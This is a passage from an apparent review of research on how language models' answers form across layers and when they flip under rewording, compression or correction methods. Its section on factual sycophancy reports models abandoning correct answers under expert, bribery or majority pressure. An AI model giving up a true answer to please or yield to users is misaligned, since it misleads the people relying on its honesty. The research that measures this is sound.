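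The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates near misses from gaps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen near miss has a better score than a randomly chosen gap, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if the right answer ranks 1st, 2nd and 5th in three near misses and 3rd and 6th in two gaps, the near miss has the better rank in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

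| Model | Near misses among wrong answers | AUC of centroid rank | AUC of output rank | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

At the onset, when answers first become readable, the right answer's centroid has a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 8 in gaps. In near misses, the right answer is therefore often the nearest or second-nearest answer at that point.

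However, the centroid rank adds little as a predictor. The final output rank does slightly better in three of the four models, and Rana doesn't test whether combining the two ranks improves on the output rank alone. Both ranks also require knowing the right answer, so they can't identify near misses in ordinary use. Confidence can be measured without the answer, which makes the large advantage over confidence less impressive.

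The result for Llama-3.2-1B is the least certain. A model that guessed at random each time would pass the near-miss test on 5% of questions, close to the 6% that Rana found. An AUC of 0.82 suggests that these weren't all lucky guesses, but it is probably based on at most about 35 near misses.

### How many dimensions the states occupy

Rana's centroids locate particular answers. In the NeurIPS paper *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) measured a more general property of the states, their intrinsic dimension. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe them. A curved sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2, even in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

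They estimated it from the distances between the states of different questions. If points fill $d$ dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. Their preferred method compares the distances to a point's 20th and 40th nearest neighbours, $T_{20}$ and $T_{40}$. Since the number of neighbours doubles between them,

$$d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(T_{40}/T_{20})}.$$

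In two dimensions, the 40th neighbour is about 41% further away than the 20th. In 20 dimensions, it is only 3.5% further away.

Joshi and colleagues study 28 models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. They give multiple-choice accuracy for 19 of them and use the Pythia models for arithmetic and for comparing years. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension mostly lie between 5 and 37, although the vectors typically have 768 to 4,096 numbers. On multiple-choice questions, the intrinsic dimension of the MLP blocks' output rises in the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. It changes more smoothly in the residual stream.

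On MMLU, accuracy rises most steeply after the peak, which Joshi and colleagues interpret as a sign that models compress information just before they commit to an answer. They stress that the evidence is correlational. The peak is also clearest in the MLP outputs, whereas the accuracy comes from a logit-lens reading of the residual stream. Unlike Rana's study, this one therefore can't show that an abrupt rise is independent of the output matrix.

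The pattern also depends on the task. In the larger Pythia models, accuracy on arithmetic starts to rise after the intrinsic dimension of the residual stream reaches a low point, not a peak. Across models that beat chance, the dimension of the last layer's MLP output has little correlation with accuracy on the four parts of MMLU (−0.09 to 0.25), but a strong negative correlation on three datasets with two answer options (−0.66 to −0.81).

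A fall in intrinsic dimension doesn't necessarily mean that states are gathering around their answers, because the estimate uses only ratios of distances. If every state moved 90% of the way to its answer's centroid, tightness would rise a hundredfold, but all distances within each answer's group would shrink by the same factor. The estimated dimension would therefore stay the same, as long as each question's nearest neighbours share its answer.

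## Which answers flip when the prompt or the weights change

Most of the studies so far follow an answer through a model on one fixed prompt. A user may care more about whether the answer would change if the question were reworded, someone disagreed, or the model were compressed. The final answer flips when one of these changes more than erases its original lead. That lead, the final margin, is therefore the natural baseline for predicting flips, and measuring it takes a single run of the original question. The path across layers is useful for this purpose only if it predicts flips better than the margin does.

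### Rewriting exam questions

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested several predictors on 500 MMLU questions. Each question had six rewrites from RUPBench, a published robustness test. Some rewrites restructure a sentence, such as changing "The pump failed" to "It was the pump that failed", and others add irrelevant information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 193 of their 2,394 rewrites (8%) wrong. Gemma 4 31B answered 428 correctly but got 185 of their 2,568 rewrites (7%) wrong.

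A predictor could score well by learning which questions are hard or which kind of rewrite flips the most answers. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues fitted each predictor on five kinds of rewrite and four-fifths of the questions, then tested it on the sixth kind and the remaining questions. They scored each predictor by its AUC for separating rewrites that flip the answer from those that don't.

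| Predictor | AUC for Qwen | Run of the rewrite it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final margin on the original question | 0.869 | none |
| Linear estimate from layer 32 of 64 | 0.683 | to layer 32 |
| Final margin, displacement at layer 32 and its later growth | 0.907 | to the end |
| Final margin, displacement at layer 52 and its growth to layer 54 | 0.953 | to layer 54 |

Displacement is the length of the difference between two residual stream vectors at the last token of the prompt, one from the original question and one from the rewritten question. Growth is the displacement at a later layer divided by the displacement at an earlier one. At layer 32, displacement alone scores 0.462, no better than guessing.

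The linear estimate also takes the direction of the displacement into account. Let $g$ be the gradient of the final margin at layer 32, which shows how fast the margin changes as the state moves in each direction, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two states. If the remaining layers were linear, the rewritten question's final margin would be

$$\hat m = m + g\cdot\delta.$$

The risk score is the predicted loss of margin divided by the original margin, so a value above 1 predicts a flip. For five of the six kinds of rewrite, no value exceeded 1, and for the sixth only 0.25% did. The estimate therefore misses nearly all the flips, and it also ranks the rewrites worse than the original margin does.

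One likely reason is that much of the rewrite's effect has not yet reached the last token at layer 32. Later attention blocks bring in more information from the altered text, and the estimate leaves this out. A linear estimate does much better near the output. On a different set of questions, Hu and colleagues added a linear estimate from layer 54 to the final margin, displacement and growth. The AUC rose from 0.974 to 1.000, though that set contained only 14 flips.

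The AUC of 0.953 is probably a little too high, because Hu and colleagues chose layers 52 to 54 after comparing several windows on the same questions. The neighbouring windows scored 0.923 and 0.916. In Gemma, the final margin alone scored 0.787, and adding displacement and growth between layers 38 and 45 of 60 raised this to 0.910.

These gains are of limited use for forecasting. The final margin is available before anyone rewrites the prompt, but the predictor that scores 0.907 requires running the rewritten prompt through the whole network, which already produces the new answer. Stopping at layer 54 skips only the last ten layers.

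The displacement compares two runs of the model, so it also differs from the path of margins described in the earlier sections. Hu and colleagues show that the internal effect of a particular rewrite adds information beyond the margin. They don't test whether the original question's path does too, for example whether an answer that settled late, or lost the lead several times, flips more easily than another answer with the same final margin.

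### Which rewrite of a question causes the flip

All six rewrites of a question share the same original margin, so that margin can't distinguish the rewrites that flip the answer from those that don't. On 92 questions, some rewrites flipped Qwen's answer and others did not. Hu and colleagues paired each rewrite that flipped the answer with each rewrite of the same question that did not, which gave 625 pairs. The rewrite that flipped the answer had the larger displacement at layer 52 in 68% of pairs and the larger growth in 78%. Combining the two measures identified it in 81% of pairs, compared with 62% for a predictor that used only the kind of rewrite.

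This is their clearest evidence that the internal measurements add information beyond the final margin, because both rewrites in a pair start from the same question and the same final margin. But the advantage did not carry over fully to ReClor, a set of reading questions that require logical reasoning. Qwen's final margin alone had an AUC of 0.956 on ReClor, while the combined score, fitted on MMLU, had 0.926. The combined score also predicted an average flip risk of 10.0%, but only 15 of the 604 rewrites (2.5%) flipped the answer. Replacing growth with the displacement at layer 54 raised the AUC to 0.978, but the researchers developed that version after seeing the first result. With so few flips, none of these differences is very certain.

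Some rewrites may also have changed what the question asked. An AI-assisted check of 100 questions rejected every example from three of the six kinds of rewrite. The combined score worked about as well on the rewrites that passed (an AUC of 0.953) as on those that failed (0.961), so changes in meaning probably don't explain its success.

Whether a rewrite flips an answer may also depend on other details of the prompt, such as the order of the options. Hu and colleagues presented rewritten ReClor questions with the options in four different orders, and kept only questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order before rewriting. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a flip in at least one order, 28 did so in exactly one and none did so in all four. Testing a single order is therefore not enough to call a rewrite harmful or an answer fragile.

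### Distance in logits and in the hidden state

The distance to a flip, as used so far, is the size of the margin in logits. It can also mean how far the hidden state itself would have to move before the answer changed. At the output layer, we can calculate this exactly. As before, the margin $m_j$ over a rival is the product of the normalised final state $h$ and $w_c - w_j$, the difference between the two answers' output vectors (their rows in the output matrix). Moving $h$ directly against $w_c - w_j$ reduces the margin faster than moving it in any other direction, so the shortest move that removes the lead has length

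$$\frac{m_j}{\lVert w_c - w_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose A leads B by 2, and the difference between their output vectors has length 0.5. The state would have to move by 4 for B to catch up. If A leads C by 3 but the difference between their output vectors has length 1.5, a move of 2 is enough for C to catch up. The answer is therefore closer to flipping to C than to B, even though A leads C by more. The usual answer margin doesn't show this because it considers only the strongest rival.

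On multiple-choice questions, this second distance adds less than the example suggests. The output vectors for A, B, C and D are the same on every question, so across questions with the same chosen letter and rival, the distance is the margin divided by a constant, and both measures rank the questions identically. The rankings can differ when the chosen letter or its rival changes between questions, or when the answers are words that differ from question to question.

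The shortest move that flips an answer is a worst case that an ordinary rewording is unlikely to match. Hu and colleagues took 72 rewrites that had flipped Qwen's answer and moved the state at layer 54 halfway back to the original question's state. This restored the right answer in 51% of cases, compared with 3% for random moves of the same length. Direction matters as well as size, so a small move may flip an answer that a larger move in another direction leaves unchanged.

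Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a related measure, the Token Constraint Bound, to show how much disturbance of the final state a prediction can withstand. It considers the whole vocabulary instead of one rival. If $o_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $w_i$ its output vector and $\mu$ the average of all output vectors weighted by probability, the bound is

$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2\,\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2}}.$$

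The numerator $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the output probabilities that the user will accept, measured as the length of a vector. The denominator measures how much those probabilities change when the state moves slightly. The bound is large if one token has nearly all the probability, or if the likely tokens have similar output vectors.

Despite its purpose, the bound doesn't give the distance to a flip. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and their output vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the formula reduces to $\epsilon/\big(\sqrt2\,p(1-p)D\big)$. The examples below use $\epsilon = 1$, as Liu and colleagues do in their experiments.

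| Margin | Length $D$ | Shortest move to a flip | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 15.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.7 |

The bound is largest in the third case, which would make that case the most stable, but the first is further from a flip. In the last case the bound is 5.7, even though the two tokens are tied and the slightest move can put one ahead. The bound is larger than the move needed for a flip in every row, because it is calculated as if the probabilities kept changing at their initial rate, when they change faster as the lead shrinks.

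The bound's relation to the margin in Llama-3.1-8B has the same problem. Their correlation was +0.62 on 360 prompts where the model was confident, but −0.40 on 309 more varied prompts. When many tokens share the probability, moving the state changes each token's probability only slightly, so the bound is large even if the top two tokens are almost tied.

Liu and colleagues also used the bound to improve prompts. On MMLU questions with unstable answers, the new prompts reduced the accuracy lost to small wording changes from 30% to 10%. But they also raised the average margin from 1.5 to 4.0, and the larger margin alone could explain the improvement.

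The printed averages for these questions also contradict each other. The effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i o_i^2$, measures how many tokens share the probability. If the margin averages 1.5, the effective vocabulary size must average at least 1.4, but the paper gives 1.01. The paper describes these results as illustrative, and they are weak evidence that the bound predicts flips better than the margin does.

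### Social pressure and the effect of instruction tuning

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) found in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* that training that greatly raises the typical margin doesn't always prevent most flips, which suggests that flips don't always depend mainly on that margin. They studied factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer under social pressure. They tested 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on factual questions with one right and one wrong option.

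They measure the margin of the right answer over the wrong one, first with a neutral prompt ($S_0$) and then with pressure towards the wrong answer ($S_t$). The shift is $\Delta S = S_t - S_0$, and an answer that was right at first flips if

$$-\Delta S > S_0.$$

How often answers flipped depended on the kind of pressure. Averaged over the models, an expert's endorsement of the wrong answer flipped 55% of answers, a user who was very sure of it 47%, an offer of a bribe 33% and a majority opinion 21%. Prompts that only described the user, or offered a reward without favouring an answer, flipped less than 1%. The neutral margin is the same in all these cases, so predicting these differences also requires some measure of the pressure.

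De Marez and colleagues compared 23 instruction-tuned models with their base versions, using only items that both versions answered correctly without pressure. The median gain in neutral margin was 10.75 logits. Overall, the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%, but the benefit varied with the pressure.

| Pressure | Median gain in neutral margin | Change in flip rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
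| The user's stated belief | +10.75 | −9.1 |
| Other people's opinions | +10.75 | −6.3 |
| Bribery | +10.75 | −0.7 |

In 3,588 comparisons with bribery prompts, 327 answers that flipped in the base models no longer flipped after instruction tuning, but 301 others began to flip. The total number of flips therefore fell by only 26.

In an invented example with five questions, a bribe lowers every margin by 3 logits in the base model and by 6 in the tuned model.

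| Question | Base, neutral | Base, bribed | Tuned, neutral | Tuned, bribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 20 | 14 |

Tuning raises the median margin from 5 to 16, but one answer still flips in each model. Question 1 flips only before tuning, and question 2 flips only after it. The margins on questions 3 to 5 grow a lot, but they were already large enough to prevent a flip. The flip rate depends on how many margins are smaller than the shift, and the median gives little information about the lowest fifth of the margins.

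Much of the 10.75-logit gain in margin also reflects a change of scale. The tuned models' neutral margins are 3.9 times as spread out as those of the base models. If tuning only multiplied every logit by four, the margins and the shifts would both quadruple and the same answers would flip. The gain is still substantial at 1.10 of each model's own standard deviations. On the same scale, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable change in how far pressure shifts the margin.

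The average also hides differences between models. Instruction tuning made 17 of the 23 models more robust to the kind of pressure that harmed them most. Five of the six exceptions have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth is Qwen3-14B. The paired comparisons come from only 87 questions and leave out any answer that tuning made wrong.

### Compressing the weights

Compression changes the weights instead of the prompt, but the number of flips again depends on the margins near zero. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies, using alterations that include rounding the weights, pruning them, removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio gave each copy and its original the same preceding text at every position and counted how often their top next tokens differed. Most of these tokens are ordinary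 words in a longer text, not answers to questions.

Unlike a bribe, compression has no preferred direction. Among positions with a small margin, it lowered the margin about as often as it raised it. Let $\rho(0)$ be the density of margins just above zero, meaning the share of positions per logit of margin, and let $\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|$ be the average size of the change in the margin. A drop of size $x$ flips roughly a share $\rho(0)\,x$ of the positions, and only half of the changes are drops, so

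$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac12\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta m|.$$

If the density of margins just above zero is 20% of positions per logit, and compression changes those margins by 0.1 logits on average, about 1% of the top tokens will flip. Positions with a margin of 10 don't affect this estimate. On the five collections of text, the measured flip rate was typically 0.93 to 1.09 times the prediction. The formula uses only margins at the output layer, so we can predict how many decisions flip without tracing their path through the layers, though we still have to run the compressed model to measure how much the margins change.

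Felicio also found that the flip rate can be estimated from the total variation between two sets of output probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in token probabilities. If two tokens go from 60% and 40% to 45% and 55%, the total variation is 0.15. Averaged over positions, total variation was close to the flip rate. The median ratio was 1.05 flips per unit of total variation, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. The ratio also held for eight models on computer code that Felicio had set aside for a test with predictions registered in advance. In another preregistered test, with new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on code.

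The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a less reliable guide to the flip rate than total variation, though compression reports use it more often. Felicio compared pairs of copies, drawn from different models and texts, whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower divergence in 11% of these pairs, but the lower total variation in only 1%.

The original model's margin also limits when the answer at each position can flip. If the top token leads by a probability of $d$, it stays first as long as the total variation at that position is below $d/2$, because that token can lose, and any other token can gain, at most the total variation. For example, a lead of 0.5 is safe if the total variation is below 0.25.

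This guarantee can show that an answer is safe, but neither it nor the formula for the flip rate can identify which of the less certain answers will flip. The formula also assumes that the size of the change is independent of the margin. Two answers with the same final margin can lose very different amounts of it when someone compresses particular layers. In Deng's experiments, for example, the wrong dip helped to predict failures after damage to late layers but not after quantisation.

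Pruning methods with similar flip rates can affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two methods on Gemma-3-4B that had nearly the same flip rate on maths problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

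## Using the path across layers to correct or flag answers

DoLa (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) picks each next token by contrasting the last layer's probabilities with those of an earlier layer, which favours tokens that gain support late in the network. This helps if the late layers correct mistakes, as in Deng's experiments, but can do harm if they introduce mistakes, as in Halawi and colleagues' experiments. Newer methods therefore use each question's path across the layers to decide whether to change the answer. They have to do this without knowing the right answer, whereas Rana needed it to move a state towards its centroid.

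### Scoring whole answers at every layer

Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a method for choosing between candidate answers of several tokens each. It runs the model once per candidate, on the question followed by that candidate, and reads every layer with the plain logit lens. The score of candidate $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$s_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\log p_\ell(v_{i,t}),$$

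where $m_i$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, and $p_\ell(v_{i,t})$ is the probability that the lens gives to its $t$-th token after the text before it.

Dividing by $m_i$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. If each token has a probability of 0.3 in a two-token answer and 0.5 in a six-token answer, the short answer has the higher total log probability (−2.4 against −4.2), but the long answer has the higher average (−0.7 against −1.2). The model would still be more likely to write the short answer in full (9% against 1.6%), so some of the errors that TRACE corrects may not be answers the model would give.

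The method first checks whether the candidates compete along one direction or several. It subtracts the candidates' average score at each layer, which leaves only their differences, and calculates

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ measures how large these differences are along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions, over the second half of the network. The result is 1 if every layer shows the same pattern of differences, apart from its strength and sign. With two candidates there is only one difference, so $d_{\text{eff}}$ is always 1.

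If $d_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds 1.0015, TRACE finds the layer with the largest lead relative to its entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. That layer's leading candidate replaces the output only if a layer in the second half has a lead more than 2.7 times the final layer's lead and the final layer's entropy is above 70% of its maximum.

Otherwise, the correction depends on the model. TRACE calculates a ratio from the model's weights, and the ratio is above 1 for nine of the 15 models tested. For these nine it computes a second score $t_i$ for each candidate, which blends the output's logits with logits from four depths between 27% and 100% of the network. The final score is $b_i$. If the lead in $t$ is no larger than the lead in $b$, the answer stays as it is. If the lead is larger, the rule checks the candidate that leads at the output. When $t$ is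 higher than $b$ for that candidate, $t_i$ replaces $b_i$ for every candidate. When it isn't, the new score is

$$2b_i - t_i = b_i + (b_i - t_i),$$

which continues the change from the blend to the output, much as DoLa does.

### Two candidates and three layers

In the invented example below, A is right, B is wrong, and $t$ is simply the average over the three layers.

| | A, question 1 | B, question 1 | A, question 2 | B, question 2 |
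|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | −0.90 | −1.30 | −1.90 | −2.30 |
| After layer 2 | −0.40 | −1.20 | −1.40 | −2.20 |
| Output ($b$) | −1.50 | −1.40 | −1.50 | −1.40 |
| Average ($t$) | −0.93 | −1.30 | −1.60 | −1.97 |
| Corrected score | −0.93 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −0.83 |

On both questions, A leads by 0.4 and then 0.8 before B overtakes it at the output. On question 1, $t$ is higher than $b$ for B, so TRACE uses $t$ and recovers the right answer. On question 2, the early scores are all 1.0 lower, so TRACE uses $2b - t$, and B's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.57.

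The same sequence of leads can thus produce opposite decisions. Ranade's first example of a typical error is a correct answer that leads through almost the whole network but loses at the end. With two candidates, the printed rule recovers such an answer only if the blend raises both scores. The $2b - t$ formula can also change an answer, but only when the blend favours the same candidate as the output by more than twice the output's margin.

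### Gains on three benchmarks

Ranade tested TRACE on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on two sets of 500 examples from HaluEval. Each example in the first set pairs a right answer with an invented one, and each example in the second pairs a faithful summary of a document with an unfaithful one. The table gives the share of questions on which the truthful candidate scores highest, averaged over the 15 models.

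| Benchmark | Before | After | Smallest gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.8% | 36.5% | +1.7 (Gemma-3-27B) | +13.3 (Ministral-3-14B) |
| HaluEval answers | 65.5% | 78.5% | +1.0 (Qwen3-30B) | +43.6 (Gemma-3-1B) |
| HaluEval summaries | 36.7% | 53.7% | +2.0 (LLaMA-30B) | +47.2 (Gemma-3-1B) |

Accuracy rose in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by 12.3 points on average. The cost was 2.3 times the usual running time.

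The gains on summaries are less impressive than they look, because 13 of the 15 models started below the 50% expected from guessing. Always picking the summary with the lower original score would average 63.3%, ten points more than TRACE, and would be more accurate than TRACE for nine of the models. Using that rule requires knowing beforehand that the scores are misleading, but its accuracy shows that they were strongly biased towards unfaithful summaries. A correction could reduce that bias without extracting any information about the document.

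The six models with a ratio of 1 or less provide clearer evidence of this. For them, if the best final score is below −1, TRACE chooses between two candidates by their scores at layer 0. No attention block has run at that point, so each token's score depends only on the token just before it, and the choice between two summaries depends only on their wording. Yet this fallback raised Phi-4-Reasoning from 26% to 56% on summaries, and the six models by 11 points on average. Those gains can't come from knowledge that the model had and then lost. Ranade also leaves layer 0 out of the calculations for several candidates, on the grounds that the lens reads the input token there.

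TruthfulQA is the better test, since most of its questions have several candidate answers. On a question about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake, all 15 models ended on a stereotype, although in most of them the truthful answer had led or nearly led in an earlier layer. TRACE recovered the truthful answer in 12 models. The layer it used ranged from the 3rd to the 31st, and the logit lens is least reliable in early layers such as the 3rd.

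Ranade compares TRACE only with the uncorrected final layer. He didn't run DoLa, though he cites a test in which it lowered Mistral-7B's score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 53.8% to 42.9%. He also didn't test any correction that uses only the final scores, such as removing a fixed bias. TRACE needs no labels to run and uses the same settings for every model, but the paper doesn't say which data he used to choose them. With a threshold of exactly 1 instead of 1.0015, accuracy would have fallen in five of the 45 combinations. The paper also reports only net gains, not how many right answers TRACE made wrong.

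### Correcting yes/no answers about patients

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, count the right answers that a correction makes wrong, an error that matters most in medicine. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a certain disease. The prompt stated the patient's gender and allowed the answers "Yes", "No" or "Questionable". Changing only the gender word changed the answer for 25% of the documents, and for 54% when the question was about hypertension.

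Their method reads the margin of "Yes" over "No" after every layer with the logit lens. It then finds the layer where the model starts to commit itself. If $p_\ell$ is the probability of "Yes" when only these two answers count, the entropy between them is

$$H_\ell = -p_\ell\log p_\ell - (1-p_\ell)\log(1-p_\ell).$$

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the answers are tied. The method searches from layer 10 to shortly before the output for the first layer where entropy falls by more than half of the largest fall in that range. It then goes back two layers, but never to a layer before 10. Suppose "Yes" has 55% at layer 14, 57% at layer 15 and 90% at layer 16. Entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.33 at layer 16, so the method takes the early margin from layer 14, where the margin is only 0.2.

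The median chosen layer was 14 in Llama and Mistral-7B, and 10 in Qwen3-8B. Layer 10 was the lower limit of the search, so in Qwen3-8B the choice didn't depend on where entropy fell for at least half of the documents.

The early margin $m_e$ and the final margin $m_l$ determine a correction $e$. If their signs differ, the answer stays as it is. If they agree and the margin has grown by more than 0.5, the method reinforces the preference, with $e = m_e$. If they agree but the margin has grown less than that, it opposes a preference for "Yes", with $e = -m_e$, and leaves a preference for "No" alone. The new margin is

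$$m' = m_l + 2\alpha e,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the value used for Llama, $\alpha = 0.5$, the correction is simply added to the margin.

| Early margin | Final margin | Action | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +4.0 | reinforce | +5.5 |
| +1.5 | +1.8 | oppose | +0.3 |
| +1.5 | +1.2 | oppose | −0.3 |
| −1.5 | −1.2 | leave | −1.2 |
| +1.5 | −2.0 | leave | −2.0 |

At this strength, opposing "Yes" changes the answer only if the lead has shrunk since the early layer.

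It is less clear how reinforcement can correct anything. If the model replies with the highest-scoring token, strengthening whichever of "Yes" and "No" already scores higher can't turn one into the other. Sakib and colleagues observe that in most of these errors the path favours the right answer but the model generates a different one. Some of those replies may have been "Questionable", which reinforcement could change to "Yes" or "No". That doesn't explain why reinforcement also made 2.4% of the right answers it was applied to wrong, compared with 0.3% for opposition. The final margin they recorded must sometimes have favoured a different answer from the one the model gave, perhaps because of random sampling or differently spelled tokens, but the paper doesn't explain why.

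### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

| Model | Task | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 diseases | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 diseases | 8.5% | 0.2% | +178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 diseases | 22.3% | 0.2% | +414 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | eligibility for clinical trials | 6.6% | 1.2% | +51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | drug use | 78.9% | 2.7% | +42 |
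| Llama-3.1-8B | biomedical research questions | 34.5% | 4.9% | +35 |

The percentages in the first row imply that the method corrected about 390 of Llama's errors but turned about 190 of its right answers into wrong ones, so its overall accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point. Mistral and Qwen lost far fewer right answers. The effect also varied by disease. Llama gained 77 right answers on diabetes but lost 39 on venous insufficiency, and it did worse overall on five of the 16 diseases.

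Other correction methods did worse. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the right answers wrong. The better of two methods that add a trained vector to the hidden state had a net gain of 19, compared with 146 for Sakib and colleagues' method on the same documents.

The strongest of their baselines that use only the output adds the same amount to every document's margin, and its best result was a net loss of 36. They also forced the model to choose between "Yes" and "No", but don't report how many errors this corrected, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from replacing replies such as "Questionable".

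The paper has no baseline that selects documents by their final margin, for instance by changing "Yes" to "No" whenever that margin is below a threshold. This would be the fairest comparison, because the final margin alone predicts many of the answer flips that occur when a question is reworded. Applying the correction to every document made 6.4% of the correct "Yes" answers wrong, compared with 0.1% when selecting documents by their path. Selection is therefore essential, but the final margin might work just as well as the path for this.

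Sakib and colleagues used labelled answers to choose $\alpha$ and the growth threshold. They got the same settings when they used 30% of the patient records to choose them and tested on the rest, so overfitting is not a serious concern on that task. The settings don't always transfer to another task. They worked unchanged on trial eligibility, but on drug use they would have caused a net loss of three correct answers.

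### Errors that depend on a misleading word

After the correction, changing the gender word altered 21.5% of Llama's answers, down from 25.1%. The share fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, but rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases. For drug use, the misleading words are mentions of alcohol and smoking. Removing them changed 31.7% of the answers before the correction and 16.8% after it.

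These improvements are mostly the same corrections counted again. If the model is right about a patient described as male and wrong about the same patient described as female, correcting the error also makes the two answers agree. The reported rates imply that about 86% of Llama's errors were of this kind.

The method corrected 19.8% of the gender-dependent errors but only 4.9% of the errors that the model made under both genders, which is better evidence that it targets gender-dependent errors. To test whether these errors were just easier to change, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer towards the right one by the same amount. This corrected 13.7% of the gender-dependent errors and 14.8% of the others. The difference therefore comes from which documents the method selects and how hard it pushes them.

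### Flagging answers without changing them

The path across layers can also help flag possible errors. Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (March 2026, not peer-reviewed), asked six instruction-tuned models whether short factual statements were true. At each layer, they recorded the logits of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their three opposites, then trained a small neural network on these logits to judge the statements. They tested the network on each of six subject areas after training it on the other five.

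| Model | The model's own answers | Classifier on the path | Classifier on one hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The classifier uses at most a few hundred numbers per statement and comes within about two points of one that uses a full hidden state of up to 4,096 numbers. For the three most accurate models, however, it beats the model's own answers by only about one point.

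The large gain in the smallest model may have little to do with the path. Lee and Yoshinaga found that the models lean towards "True". Suppose that the final layer's logit for "True" is higher than its logit for "False" by 3 on true statements and by 1 on false ones. The model then answers "True" every time and is right half the time, but a threshold of 2 on that difference would separate the statements perfectly. Their labelled training statements would have let them set such a threshold, but they report no classifier that uses only the final layer's logits. They also don't report how many right answers would become wrong if the classifier's answers replaced the model's.

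In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues follow how the hidden state moves from layer to layer, without decoding answers. They argue that classifiers trained on a single layer tend to learn surface wording instead of the structure of the reasoning.

In *Tracing Logit Trajectories Across Layer Depth* (ACL 2026), Jung and Jung keep the direction of each layer's change as well as its size. They treat the change in logits between neighbouring layers as a vector and combine these vectors over a whole dataset. Suppose one layer adds 2 to the logit of "safe" and subtracts 1 from that of "unsafe", and the next layer adds 1 to "safe" and 2 to "unsafe". The two changes are at right angles but have the same length, so a measure of size alone would not distinguish them. Across six languages and five language tasks, Jung and Jung report consistent patterns that often don't show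 up in baselines that reduce each change to a single divergence or similarity score. They also apply the method to safety classification, where no single rule defines what counts as unsafe, and measure both how visibly the paths separate the classes and how well the texts can be classified from them.
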